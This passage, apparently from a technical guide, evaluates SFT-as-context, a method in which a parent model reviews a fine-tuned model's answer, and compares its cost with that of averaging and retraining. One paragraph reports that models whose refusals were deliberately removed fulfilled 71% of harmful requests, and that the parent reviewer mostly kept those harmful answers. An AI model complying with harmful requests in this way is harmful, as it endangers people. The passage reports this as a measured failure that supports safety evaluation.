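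In the SFT-as-context method, the fine-tuned model first answers the request. The parent model then receives the request, that answer without its reasoning, and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement. The parent's response goes to the user. The table shows average scores and the share of the gap between the two models that the method recovered.

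| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 95.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 94.1% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 | 91.6% |
| IFEval, programming models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 | 99.4% |
| Reading comprehension, programming models | 86.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 88.3% |
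| Nutrition models: answering in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 | 95.2% |
| Nutrition models: recognizing non-food requests | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 | 98.9% |

Some requests need both models' skills, so sending each request to the better-suited model would not match SFT-as-context. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the parent model got both the answer and the formatting right 21.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 15.1% of the time. Always picking the better of their two answers would give 27.2%, while SFT-as-context reached 30.7%.

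The extra pass alone is not enough. When the fine-tuned nutrition models reviewed their own answers, they replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time, even though the prompt told them to. Prompting therefore did not easily recover the old skill, and SFT-as-context works around the loss without repairing the fine-tuned model.

### What the second pass costs

The developer has to run two models in sequence, and the user waits for both. The parent model also has to process the first answer. Tang and colleagues counted the tokens that each model generated.

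| Test | Fine-tuned model | Parent | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13,814 | 698 | 5% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 7,469 | 972 | 13% |
| Programming | 14,347 | 350 | 2% |
| Reading comprehension | 10,799 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Nutrition, English | 415 | 823 | 198% |
| Nutrition, other languages | 870 | 1,252 | 144% |

The extra computation looks small for mathematics and programming because the fine-tuned models already write thousands of tokens of reasoning. It is large compared with using the parent alone. On reading comprehension, the system generates almost 10,800 tokens before the parent writes an eight-token answer.

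The method also fails to restore safety. In a separate test on models whose refusals had been deliberately removed, harmful requests succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 17% for the parent models and 62% under SFT-as-context. The parent tended to keep the harmful answer it was given.

For the same reason, SFT-as-context is unlikely to restore variety. If the fine-tuned model always supplies the same pun, a parent model told to keep good answers will usually return it. Tang and colleagues did not measure this.

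### When to repair and when to retrain

The choice depends on what the developer still has and on which test brought the behavior back.

| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| A saved checkpoint meets the limits on variety and skills | Use that checkpoint |
| Narrowing is mild, and answers stay sound at a temperature of 1.2 or so | Raise the temperature for open-ended requests |
| Good alternatives appear when the prompt asks for several | Ask for a list, with or without probabilities |
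| Both the fine-tuned and earlier weights are available | Average them at several ratios and test each mix |
| The fine-tuned model is someone else's, and requests need old and new skills together | Try SFT-as-context, if the delay is acceptable |
| The training set has as few modes as the model | Change the set and retrain |
| No mix meets the limits, or brief retraining does not bring the skill back | Return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain |
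| The model has stopped refusing harmful requests | Withdraw it and retrain from a checkpoint that still refuses |

Averaging is usually worth trying before retraining, because testing α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 takes three evaluations and no training. Each mix has to meet the same limits as any other checkpoint.

With a few thousand preferred responses, retraining is often the better permanent fix because the run is short, whereas a second model adds computation to every request. For the English nutrition requests, a second model would generate an average of 823 extra tokens per request. Retraining also lets the developer address the cause by adding different good responses or lowering the learning rate. Retraining with the same data and settings would probably cause the same loss of variety or skills.

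Repair makes more sense when the original run was expensive, the training data is no longer available, or only one application needs more variety. If reinforcement learning comes next, the developer should restore variety in the weights first, because a KL penalty at best keeps the starting model's proportions among equally good answers. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from an averaged model than when it started from either an early or a late SFT checkpoint.
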